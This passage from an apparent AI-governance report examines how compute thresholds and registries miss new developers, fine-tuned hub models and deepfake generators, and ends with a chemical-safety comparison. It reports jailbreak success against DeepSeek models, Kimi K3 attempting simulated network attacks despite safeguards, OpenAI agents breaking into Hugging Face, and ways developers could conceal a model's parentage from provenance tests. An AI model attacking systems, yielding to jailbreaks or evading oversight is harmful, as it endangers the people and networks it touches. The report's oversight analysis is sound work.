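Local governments offset part of the cost of filing. Qian found that dozens of cities pay firms between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for a filing. The top payment, about $715,000, is more than the $535,000 that the start-up MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model. Such payments give little-known firms a strong reason to file, while a fine does not if they expect never to be caught. The payments also make the filing totals a less reliable measure of AI development, since some firms may file mainly for the money.

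The more serious objection is that the filing system helps the government control what people can read and write. The 2023 Measures require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and the Carnegie Endowment identified information control as a central goal of all three sets of rules behind the lists. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) says political requirements are increasingly built into the design and operation of AI systems. The lighter registration extends this control to small app makers, because they qualify only if they use a model whose answers officials have already accepted.

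Another country could record developers and the models they build on without asking for a list of banned words. Giving up the power to block a launch would be harder. That power lets officials censor a chatbot before anyone uses it, but it also gives Chinese firms much of their reason to file. Britain's register offers a little evidence that a requirement can help even without penalties. It had fewer than ten entries in 2022, when taking part was voluntary, and about 80 by 2025, after the government made it compulsory for central departments. But ministers can order their own departments to comply, while a small private developer that faces no penalty has much less reason to do so.

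## DeepSeek and other new entrants that rose below the thresholds

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, was on China's filing list before most people outside China had heard of it. It had no reason under American or European rules to contact officials in either place. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model that it rated as about equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which reasons in writing before it answers and came close to o1, then OpenAI's best public reasoning model. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order the same day, but R1 was far below the order's threshold anyway.

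### How much compute V3 took

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so N in the usual formula is 37 billion. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

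That is a third of the EU's threshold for the heaviest duties and a thirtieth of the American one. The mixture-of-experts design kept the model below the EU threshold. If every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters, training on the same text would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times that threshold.

DeepSeek also published its chip time, which allows a rough check of the operation count. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Dividing the total operations by the chip-seconds gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That is plausible for a large run, so the two figures are consistent, though both come from DeepSeek.

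DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further with reinforcement learning. It reported in the version of its R1 paper published in Nature in September 2025 that this step cost $294,000 for about 147,000 chip hours, 5% of the chip hours used for V3.

### What the low prices leave out

DeepSeek V3's full training cost $5.576 million, assuming each chip hour costs $2 to rent. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts such sums with Stanford's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The dollar figures exaggerate the difference in computing. Llama cost 30 times as much as V3 but, by Epoch AI's estimate, took less than 12 times as many operations. The rest of the gap comes from the higher price per operation assumed for Llama.

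DeepSeek states in its report that the figure also excludes earlier research and test runs, which can cost more than the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares the financial accounts of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai with the likely cost of the models they released, and finds that final runs made up less than half of their spending on research computing. If DeepSeek followed the same pattern, the computing behind V3 cost more than $11 million, excluding salaries. DeepSeek also needed a cluster of 2,048 advanced chips to train V3.

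A three-person firm could not have copied DeepSeek's V3 for $5.6 million. A new entrant like DeepSeek has a large staff, a research programme and a lot of hardware, which officials could in principle notice. A compute threshold does not capture most of this because it is based only on the number of operations used to train one model.

### Why the same ability takes less compute each year

Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. They choose better training text, adjust the parameters more effectively after each batch, and use designs such as mixture-of-experts that leave most of the model idle at any moment. Other techniques cut the cost of training without reducing the number of operations. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips handle faster, but an 8-bit operation still counts as one operation.

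Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees according to The Decoder, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 a year later. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company reports that K3's methods turn compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. The nine-month doubling estimate cited earlier implies the same yearly gain. At that rate, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in mid-2025, twice the EU threshold, could be matched in mid-2026 with 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

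Dean Ball predicted this problem in Hyperdimensional's 2024 *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Compute, unlike revenue, is a cost, so companies would try to reduce it even without a rule. Ball thought lawmakers would face a bad choice. If they raised the threshold to keep up with the leaders, smaller developers would soon reach the same abilities below it. If they left it alone, it would eventually cover much of the industry.

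DeepSeek confirmed the first half of this argument within a year. Ball also saw little value in covering only the largest companies, because they already took safety seriously. That reasoning looks much weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Distillation reduces the compute further, because a model can learn to reason from a stronger model's worked answers instead of by trial and error. DeepSeek used one of its own R1-series models to teach V3 this way. After the main run and the extension to longer texts, the rest of V3's training, including this distillation, took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip hours.

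Distillation is disputed when the teacher model belongs to another company. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

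K3 gives the second view some support. It topped a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model that only copied its rivals would be unlikely to beat them, but one leaderboard is weak evidence, and a model can learn from a rival in one subject and surpass it in another.

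The source of the answers also matters for oversight. A company that distils a closed model has to send the model's owner a very large number of queries, which the owner may notice. If the model is open-weight, the company can run it on its own computers without anyone outside needing to know.

### The 2026 models and the two thresholds

The leading Chinese models have since grown. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) give enough detail for the same calculation:

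| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Main training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | Not published | Probably between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ |

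The formula puts V4 Pro's main training run 3% below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek then trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding and distilled them into one model. This work could easily have added the missing 3%. The formula also omits some of the computing needed to relate distant parts of a long text. V4 Pro is therefore probably above the threshold, though the allowed 30% error would let DeepSeek estimate in good faith that it was not.

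Moonshot did not publish K3's token count, chips or chip hours, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3's Pre-training Explained*. But the formula also gives the number of tokens K3 would need to reach each threshold. With 104 billion parameters in use, K3 would pass 10²⁵ operations after 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for the much smaller K2. With as much text as V4 Pro, it would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. To reach 10²⁶, it would have needed 160 trillion tokens. The world's entire stock of text is around 300 trillion tokens, according to an estimate cited in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). K3's training compute is therefore very likely above the EU's upper threshold and below the one that California, New York and Illinois use.

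Z.ai, another Beijing company, crossed the EU threshold long before either of them. Epoch AI estimates that training its GLM-4, from early 2024, took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator who ranked Chinese developers by compute that year would have put Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, well ahead of DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek was about to change the industry.

Z.ai would not have met the revenue tests either, although investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026. Its revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and had doubled every year since 2022. If that growth continued, its revenue would first pass California's $500 million threshold in 2028. It would then count as a large developer from January 2029 if it had also trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

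These companies are no longer short of money. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and DeepSeek's founder reportedly hoped to spend some 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) within half a year, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek, Zhipu and Kimi Compete for Survival at the Frontier* (2026). DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together had annualised revenue of only about $2 billion, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. With this funding, one of the three could cross the 10²⁶ threshold before its revenue made it a large developer.

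### How far behind the newcomers are

The American testing office CAISI measures the gap with a method from school examinations. It gives each model i one level of ability, θᵢ, and each task j one level of difficulty, δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It estimates each model's ability from the results of many models on many tasks, then finds when the American frontier reached the same level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Each 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

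| Model and type of ability | Released | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |

DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of only three to six months for V4 Pro's reasoning. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On a 2024 mathematics contest for high-school students, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On a private CAISI test that requires rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and DeepSeek could not have trained on the private ones, so CAISI's longer estimate deserves more weight.

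Open AI models are catching up with closed ones at hacking, according to results from Britain's AI Security Institute that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in *Import AI 465* (2026). Recent open models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks with many steps.

CAISI and the British institute tested K3 together. In one test, K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

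K3 was well behind the leaders, but the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network used in the tests had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

Moonshot released a successor, K3.1 Pro, on 24 October. The company reported that the model scored 65.7% on a test of computer tasks, close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Huxiu's *The Tragedy of Kimi* (2026). DeepSeek's own figures differed greatly from CAISI's, so Moonshot's score alone is weak evidence that the overall gap has closed.

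### Who noticed the newcomers, and when

The press noticed these developments. K3 came out on 16 July 2026, and the same day Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described the alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. Government testers were slow at first but became much faster. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, eight months after R1's release. It took three weeks for GLM-5.2 and one week for K3, which it evaluated with the British institute.

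Because of the early delay, people had been using DeepSeek's models for months before any government published evidence that they were easy to jailbreak. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in that first evaluation that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. By then, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

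Independent monitors were slower than the press to cover these companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades leading companies in its AI Safety Index. The first edition, in December 2024, covered six companies, including Zhipu but not DeepSeek, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The index added DeepSeek in July 2025, half a year after R1's release, and included Alibaba Cloud by that December, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety*. It added Mistral in July 2026, although Epoch AI lists a Mistral model from early 2024 as above 10²⁵ FLOP.

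The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still omits Moonshot. The institute chose the nine companies partly from Arena's rankings of 11 April, three months before K3, but CAISI had already found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release. The institute kept DeepSeek for another edition even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time. A short list can favour the companies already on it even when no legal definition dictates the selection. Inclusion doesn't guarantee much information either, since DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey.

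The claim that oversight systematically misses new entrants is too strong if it means that nobody notices them. But no government outside China required DeepSeek to tell officials about V3 or R1 before release. Caputo argues that even the EU's rules depend in practice on officials knowing which few companies matter. Officials who follow the news will learn of a new company on the day of its launch, but its model's weights may already be online by then.

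Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July and published the weights ten days later, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Even this short delay gave the testers time to publish their results on 23 July, three days before anyone could download the model. K3 probably fell under the EU's duty to notify, if Moonshot offered it there, but that duty does not include a waiting period, so Moonshot could have released the weights on the first day.

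Defenders of short lists can answer that the lag gives officials warning. If a closed American model can carry out a certain attack today, officials should expect an open-weight model to match it in roughly four to eight months. This is a good reason to test the leading developers' models thoroughly, even if nobody can guess which newcomer will come next. But the lag helps officials forecast only what models will be able to do, so they could not have used it to predict that DeepSeek's safeguards would fail against a common jailbreak.

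### Start-ups that have little to show

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were easy to notice because they published their models, but some heavily funded American start-ups have published very little. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, also without a product.

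A start-up with $3 billion could train a model using 10²⁶ operations for about $70 million, just over 2% of its money. It could therefore cross the American state threshold without any sales, and outsiders would have little way to tell.

Thinking Machines released a model called Inkling on 15 July 2026, a year after that funding round and a day before K3. Fortune (2026) reports that the American newcomer used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese newcomer Moonshot, to generate some of the early data for Inkling's later training. K2.5's weights are open, so Thinking Machines could have run the model privately.

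The checks that detected the Chinese developers do not work on a company that keeps its model private. The Future of Life Institute looks mainly for companies that have deployed very capable models, Arena can rank only models that people can try, and CAISI cannot download unpublished weights. The cloud company that rents chips to such a start-up would know far more about it than any of these organizations.

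## Fine-tuned and altered models on public model hubs

Far more developers alter an existing model than train a large one from scratch. Many of them publish the result on a hub, a website where anyone can download models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted more than 3 million public models by the end of November, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Chinese models lead open-source AI worldwide* (2026). Very few of the people who made those models would appear on any of the American lists.

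### How many models name a parent

A developer who uploads a model to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its parent, the model it came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. They counted 191,072 pairs of parent and fine-tuned child. Each child in that count has one parent, so about 10% of all models had a tag showing they were fine-tuned from another. A separate comparison of licences covers 320,065 parent-child pairs, which must include other changes, such as merged models and compressed copies. That would bring the share with a tagged parent to roughly 17%.

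The true share of models derived from others is probably higher, because developers declare parentage themselves. Some forget the tag, and others may prefer to hide their model's origin. A third of the models had no model card, and cards were missing far more often among models with no declared relatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used paid, trained annotators to work out the origins of 2,875 popular models because the hub's records often omit them. Nobody has done the same for the millions of other models, so it is unclear how many of those without a declared parent really have none.

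Counts of descendants differ widely even for the best-known model family, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, which has more descendants than any other. The figures below come from Hugging Face (2026), a later Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes, Alibaba's statement to Fortune (2026), and ifeng.

| Month in 2026 | Who counted | Derivatives of Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| March | Hugging Face | More than 113,000 |
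| March | Hugging Face, including every model tagged "Qwen" | More than 200,000 |
| July | Hugging Face | 151,448 |
| August | Alibaba | More than 300,000 |
| November | Hugging Face | More than 170,000 |

Alibaba's figure is about twice Hugging Face's for the previous month, perhaps because it includes models on other hubs or uses a looser definition. Google's models came second in July with 82,506 derivatives, and Meta's had about 58,000. Unsloth, a community account that publishes models compressed or prepared for fine-tuning, ranked between them. Many of its models are copies of Qwen, so models fine-tuned from those copies also derive indirectly from Qwen. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the popularity of open models, also takes its data on derivatives from Hugging Face, so it can't serve as an independent check.

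Laufer and colleagues found that some families have chains of nearly 40 generations, and information disappears along the way. A child's model card is about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30% of derivatives have cards that contain phrases such as "automatically generated". The licence differs in about 15% of parent-child pairs, and the child's is usually more permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the terms, but the two licences that most often replace it have no such conditions. A developer who downloads a later derivative may therefore never learn of Google's restrictions on the original.

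### Which models people download

Most models on the hub have hardly any users. By the end of July 2026, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to a Hugging Face report summarised by Wallstreetcn. That 1.5% is still about 44,000 models.

A year earlier, Longpre and colleagues had found a smaller share of models below 200 downloads, about 55%. The hub's growth can't explain the whole difference, because the share would have risen only to about 71% even if every model added since then had stayed below 200. The two counts must therefore use different methods.

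Another common figure, Hugging Face's March claim that the 200 most popular models took 49.6% of downloads, appears to be a mistake. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage, but for all 2,875 models that were among the top 200 in at least one week over five years. Downloads are therefore concentrated, but considerably less than Hugging Face's claim suggests.

Many people download a popular model from someone other than its developer. Three groups that mainly convert models into more convenient formats (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Much of this work is quantization, which stores each parameter with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller computer. DeepSeek can't tell from its own download page how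 many people use such copies. But if officials found a dangerous flaw in a popular open-weight model, they could reach many of its users by contacting a few groups like these.

Download counts are a poor measure of risk. Automated tests repeatedly download some old models that almost nobody uses. A company may download a model once and then serve it to a million customers, and a criminal also needs only one copy.

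### Models that imitate real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, shows how much harm can come from models that no compute threshold would catch. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt analysed the metadata of models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a hub popular with makers of AI images. They identified almost 35,000 image generators altered to produce pictures of particular people. Most were on Civitai, and together they had almost 15 million downloads since November 2022.

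About 96% of the variants depicted women. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many listings signalled that the model was meant for making sexual images without consent. The base models were versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. Laufer and colleagues found separately that one of the Flux models had more models derived directly from it than any other model on Hugging Face.

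Making a variant could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. In that time, even an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, could perform at most about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/350,000 of the EU's lower threshold. If lawmakers cut every compute threshold a thousandfold, all of these models would still fall below it.

Officials would also have found few of these variants by watching the most popular downloads, because the variants averaged about 430 downloads each, far fewer than a hub's leading models. The researchers found them because the uploaders had described what the models were for. The total is therefore a minimum, since this kind of search can miss models with vague or misleading names and can't count models that people made at home and never uploaded.

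Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from its card payment processors. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had responded by uploading more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

American lawmakers have concentrated on the images that AI models produce. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But the Act does not require a hub to remove the model that produced an image. Britain has gone further on child sexual abuse material. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a British bill that would criminalise AI models optimised to create images of child sexual abuse.

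Altering a language model can be cheap. In *Position*, Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) put the computing for one altered version at between 1 and 500 chip hours, compared with 7.7 million for Meta's Llama 3. At $2 an hour, that is between $2 and $1,000. Yet later training can weaken the original developer's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*.

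### Cursor's Composer 2 and its Chinese parent

Large companies also leave out where their models came from. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that the model was a further-trained version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Soon afterward, a user examining the tool's network traffic noticed that the model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5".

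Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open base. He said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into that base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it a "miss" not to have named Kimi from the start. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

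The clearest duty to disclose came from a contract. Under Moonshot's licence, companies that earn more than $20 million a month from a product must display the model's name prominently in it. Cursor earned more than that, but its arrangement through Fireworks AI may have replaced the standard terms, and Moonshot did not complain publicly.

No American law appears to have required disclosure of Composer 2's parent model, K2.5. The earlier estimate for Kimi K2, from which Moonshot developed K2.5, was 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. If K2.5 took at least that much, and Robinson is right that it accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's total, Composer 2 took at least 1.2 × 10²⁵. It could have taken several times more and still been below the 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws. Even for models above the threshold, California does not include the name of a parent model among the basic facts a developer must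 publish.

The position in the EU is less clear. On Robinson's figure, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot, which is about nine times the one-third rule's threshold. Composer 2 may also have exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. If Cursor offered it in the EU, and if a model specialised in coding counts as general-purpose, Cursor had the duties of a provider. These include publishing a summary of the training content, and the European Commission's template has a place for the names of any general-purpose models that the provider modified. However, the Commission could not fine a provider for a missing summary until August.

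Registered apps in China must display the name of the model they use, so a Chinese user of a small app may know more about the model behind it than Cursor's customers knew about theirs in March.

Composer 2 is also missing from the counts of derivatives on Hugging Face, because Cursor did not publish its weights. It is part of a wider trend of American organisations building on Chinese models. Wallstreetcn reports that most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were altered or converted versions of Chinese ones. That count does not include closed products such as Composer 2, and nobody has a list of those.

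### Testing for an undeclared parent

If Cursor had changed the internal name, outsiders would have needed another way to identify the parent model. Researchers have developed two main types of test. When the weights of both models are public, they can compare the models' parameters or how the models process the same input. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a child still resembles its parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests how far this resemblance extends by comparing children with their parents, grandparents, great-grandparents and unrelated models.

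A tester can see only a closed model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same prompts to a suspected derivative, its possible parent and a group of unrelated models. They record how often the suspected derivative produces the same next token as each of the others. Unrelated models often agree too, because many sentences have an obvious next word, so the researchers check whether the suspected derivative agrees with its possible parent significantly more often than with the unrelated models.

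A simple version of the calculation uses the difference between two proportions. If the suspect agrees with its possible parent on a share p₁ of n prompts, and with the closest unrelated model on a share p₂, then:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the average of p₁ and p₂. Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 500. Then z is about 5.4, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in ten million tests. If the suspect matches the possible parent on only 520, z is about 0.9, and a difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. A tester comparing many possible parents needs a stricter standard, because one of them may look similar by chance.

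Nikolic and colleagues tried their test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. It found 80% to 90% of the true pairs of parent and derivative models, and 5% to 10% of the pairs it identified were wrong. A positive result may be enough to justify asking a company some questions, but it is weak evidence for a fine.

Searching an entire hub would produce many more false accusations. Suppose 1,000 of a hub's 3 million models descend from one dangerous model, and officials want to find them all. A test that detects 85% of the descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other models would find 850 descendants but also flag about 3,000 unrelated models. Only 22% of the flagged models would be real descendants. A provenance test is therefore much more useful for checking a model already under suspicion, such as Composer 2, than for searching a whole hub.

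The published error rates may also be too low for developers who want to hide which base model they used. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that looks for all of a model's ancestors at once. In one trial, the test had to pick out a parent and a grandparent from ten candidates. The researchers took the correct answers from the tags in which developers name their base models. Developers who add an honest tag have little reason to disguise the parent. There is no similar set of known answers for developers who conceal it, and heavy retraining like Cursor's could make the resemblance harder to detect.

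*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers which model in a family came from which, but assumes that the researcher has every member. On a public hub, a developer may have deleted a parent model or never published it. The method could then link a grandchild directly to its grandparent, and officials would not learn that somebody else had altered the model in between.

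### Who should be responsible for an altered model

Williams and colleagues use the term downstream developer for anyone who modifies another developer's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by adding software around it. They set out three ways for governments to deal with the risks:

| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on downstream developers | Test the altered model for new dangerous abilities and report incidents | There are too many developers, and small ones may lack the necessary information about the original |
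| Duties on the original developer | Build in safeguards and limit what others may change | It cannot foresee every change, and may become too restrictive |
| Liability and guidance | Clarify who must pay for harm, and publish advice on good practice | It may do too little about serious risks |

They recommend issuing guidance now and having any rules for original developers cover the risk of later changes to their models. They would place direct duties only on downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and would use criteria to exclude the rest.

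That order makes sense for closed models. If a company fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the developer can check the training data, test the result and cut off the customer. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this. It can still test before release how easily others could undo its safeguards, and delay publication if the results are worrying. Afterwards its only control is the licence, which often changes within a generation.

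Direct duties would suit a company such as Cursor, which has lawyers, revenue and a product with its name on it. Cursor could also easily test Composer 2, which Moonshot could not have done before Cursor made it. The same duties would achieve little against an anonymous person who makes a deepfake model in 15 minutes, because that person won't file a risk assessment. Criminal law and removal of the model by the hub are more promising in such cases.

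Liability depends on tracing the harm to somebody who can pay. Victims may not know which model produced a fake picture, let alone who altered that model. A reliable record of which model each altered version came from would help them, and would also help a downstream developer show that a fault was already in the original.

### Too many to inspect

Many open-source developers would object that most derivatives are harmless, and the evidence largely supports them. Of the 18 direct children of one IBM model that Laufer and colleagues examined, 13 were only compressed copies. Among Hugging Face downloads where the model's size is known, 83% are of models with fewer than 1 billion parameters and 1% are of models with over 100 billion. People mostly use small models for tasks such as sorting documents or labelling pictures. Requiring the makers of these models to file safety plans would burden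 hobbyists and students for very little benefit.

There are also too many derivatives for people to examine individually. Developers added between 180 and 210 derivatives of Qwen a day in the first seven months of 2026. Spending one hour on each of these alone would require about 25 inspectors working eight hours every day, equal to about three-quarters of the EU AI Office's regulation and compliance team.

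This is a good argument against inspecting every model, but not against inspecting some. The difficulty is choosing which ones. If one in every 1,000 of Qwen's 170,000 derivatives were dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of including no dangerous ones.

Officials would do better to start with the most capable parent models. For example, they could download the fine-tuned versions of Kimi K3, run a short automatic test of hacking ability and safeguards on each, and send specialists only those that differ sharply from the original. They could also search model descriptions, as the Oxford researchers did. Both methods would miss a model presented as a homework helper if its maker hid the parent model, and they would also miss developers who never upload their models.

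## Chemical plants: the Texas fertilizer store that had not reported to Homeland Security

American officials have been looking for unreported chemical sites since 2008, far longer than anyone has looked for unreported AI developers. Auditors have published much of what was found.

The search became urgent after the evening of 17 April 2013, when a fire at the West Fertilizer Company, a store in the small Texas city of West, caused about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate to explode. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the explosion killed 12 emergency responders and 3 members of the public and injured more than 260 people. It destroyed or badly damaged nearly 200 homes, three schools, a nursing home and an apartment complex.

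Farmers use ammonium nitrate as a fertilizer, but it can also be made into a bomb. In 1995 a terrorist mixed it with fuel oil and killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Partly because of such attacks, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) required sites with dangerous chemicals to report to it. At a hearing in August 2013, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee pointed out that DHS did not know the store in West existed until the explosion.

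### What other agencies knew

The store had not hidden its stock. By 2012 it had told Texas officials that it held 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) knew that it had 110,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a fertilizer that becomes a toxic gas if it escapes. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers* and the Chemical Safety Board describe how each set of rules applied:

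| Set of rules | Ammonium nitrate | Anhydrous ammonia |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning (Texas) | Reported | Reported |
| Accident prevention (EPA) | Not covered | Reported |
| Process safety (federal workplace regulator) | Not covered | Store claimed an exemption for retailers |
| Anti-terrorism (DHS) | Not reported, duty uncertain | Not reported, though 11 times the threshold |

The two middle rows mostly show exemption by design. The EPA had left ammonium nitrate off its list of chemicals, so the store's accident-prevention plan covered only ammonia. The plan listed toxic leaks, equipment failure and earthquakes as hazards, but not fire or explosion. The workplace regulator exempted shops that earned more than half their income from direct sales to users. When it moved to narrow that exemption in 2015, the fertilizer industry counted more than 3,800 shops that would lose it.

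The store had not reported to DHS, although it had 110,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia and any site with at least 10,000 pounds had to report. It is less clear whether the store also had to report its ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded. The threshold for ammonium nitrate fertilizer was 2,000 pounds, and the store's 270 tons were 270 times that. But DHS had set this threshold to prevent theft, so it counted only fertilizer in containers ready for transport, such as bags and tank cars. The store kept its fertilizer loose in plywood bins, which probably did not count. DHS officials later said they could not be certain whether the store should have reported its ammonium nitrate, because they didn't know how it had been stored and had not visited after the explosion.

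A report to DHS might not have saved anyone. The department said it might not have rated the store high-risk, and its rules addressed terrorism rather than accidental fires. The reports the store did file had not prepared the firefighters either. The Chemical Safety Board lists poor knowledge of the fertilizer's dangers and a lack of planning for a fire at the site among the factors in their deaths. The missing report is therefore good evidence that a regulator can overlook a dangerous site for years, but it only weakly suggests that a longer list of sites would have prevented the disaster.

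### A programme that waited for sites to come forward

DHS began its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme in 2007. The programme listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. A site that acquired more than the threshold had 60 days to report its location, chemicals and quantities in an online form. DHS used the forms to decide which sites were high-risk, and only those sites had to write a security plan and accept inspections.

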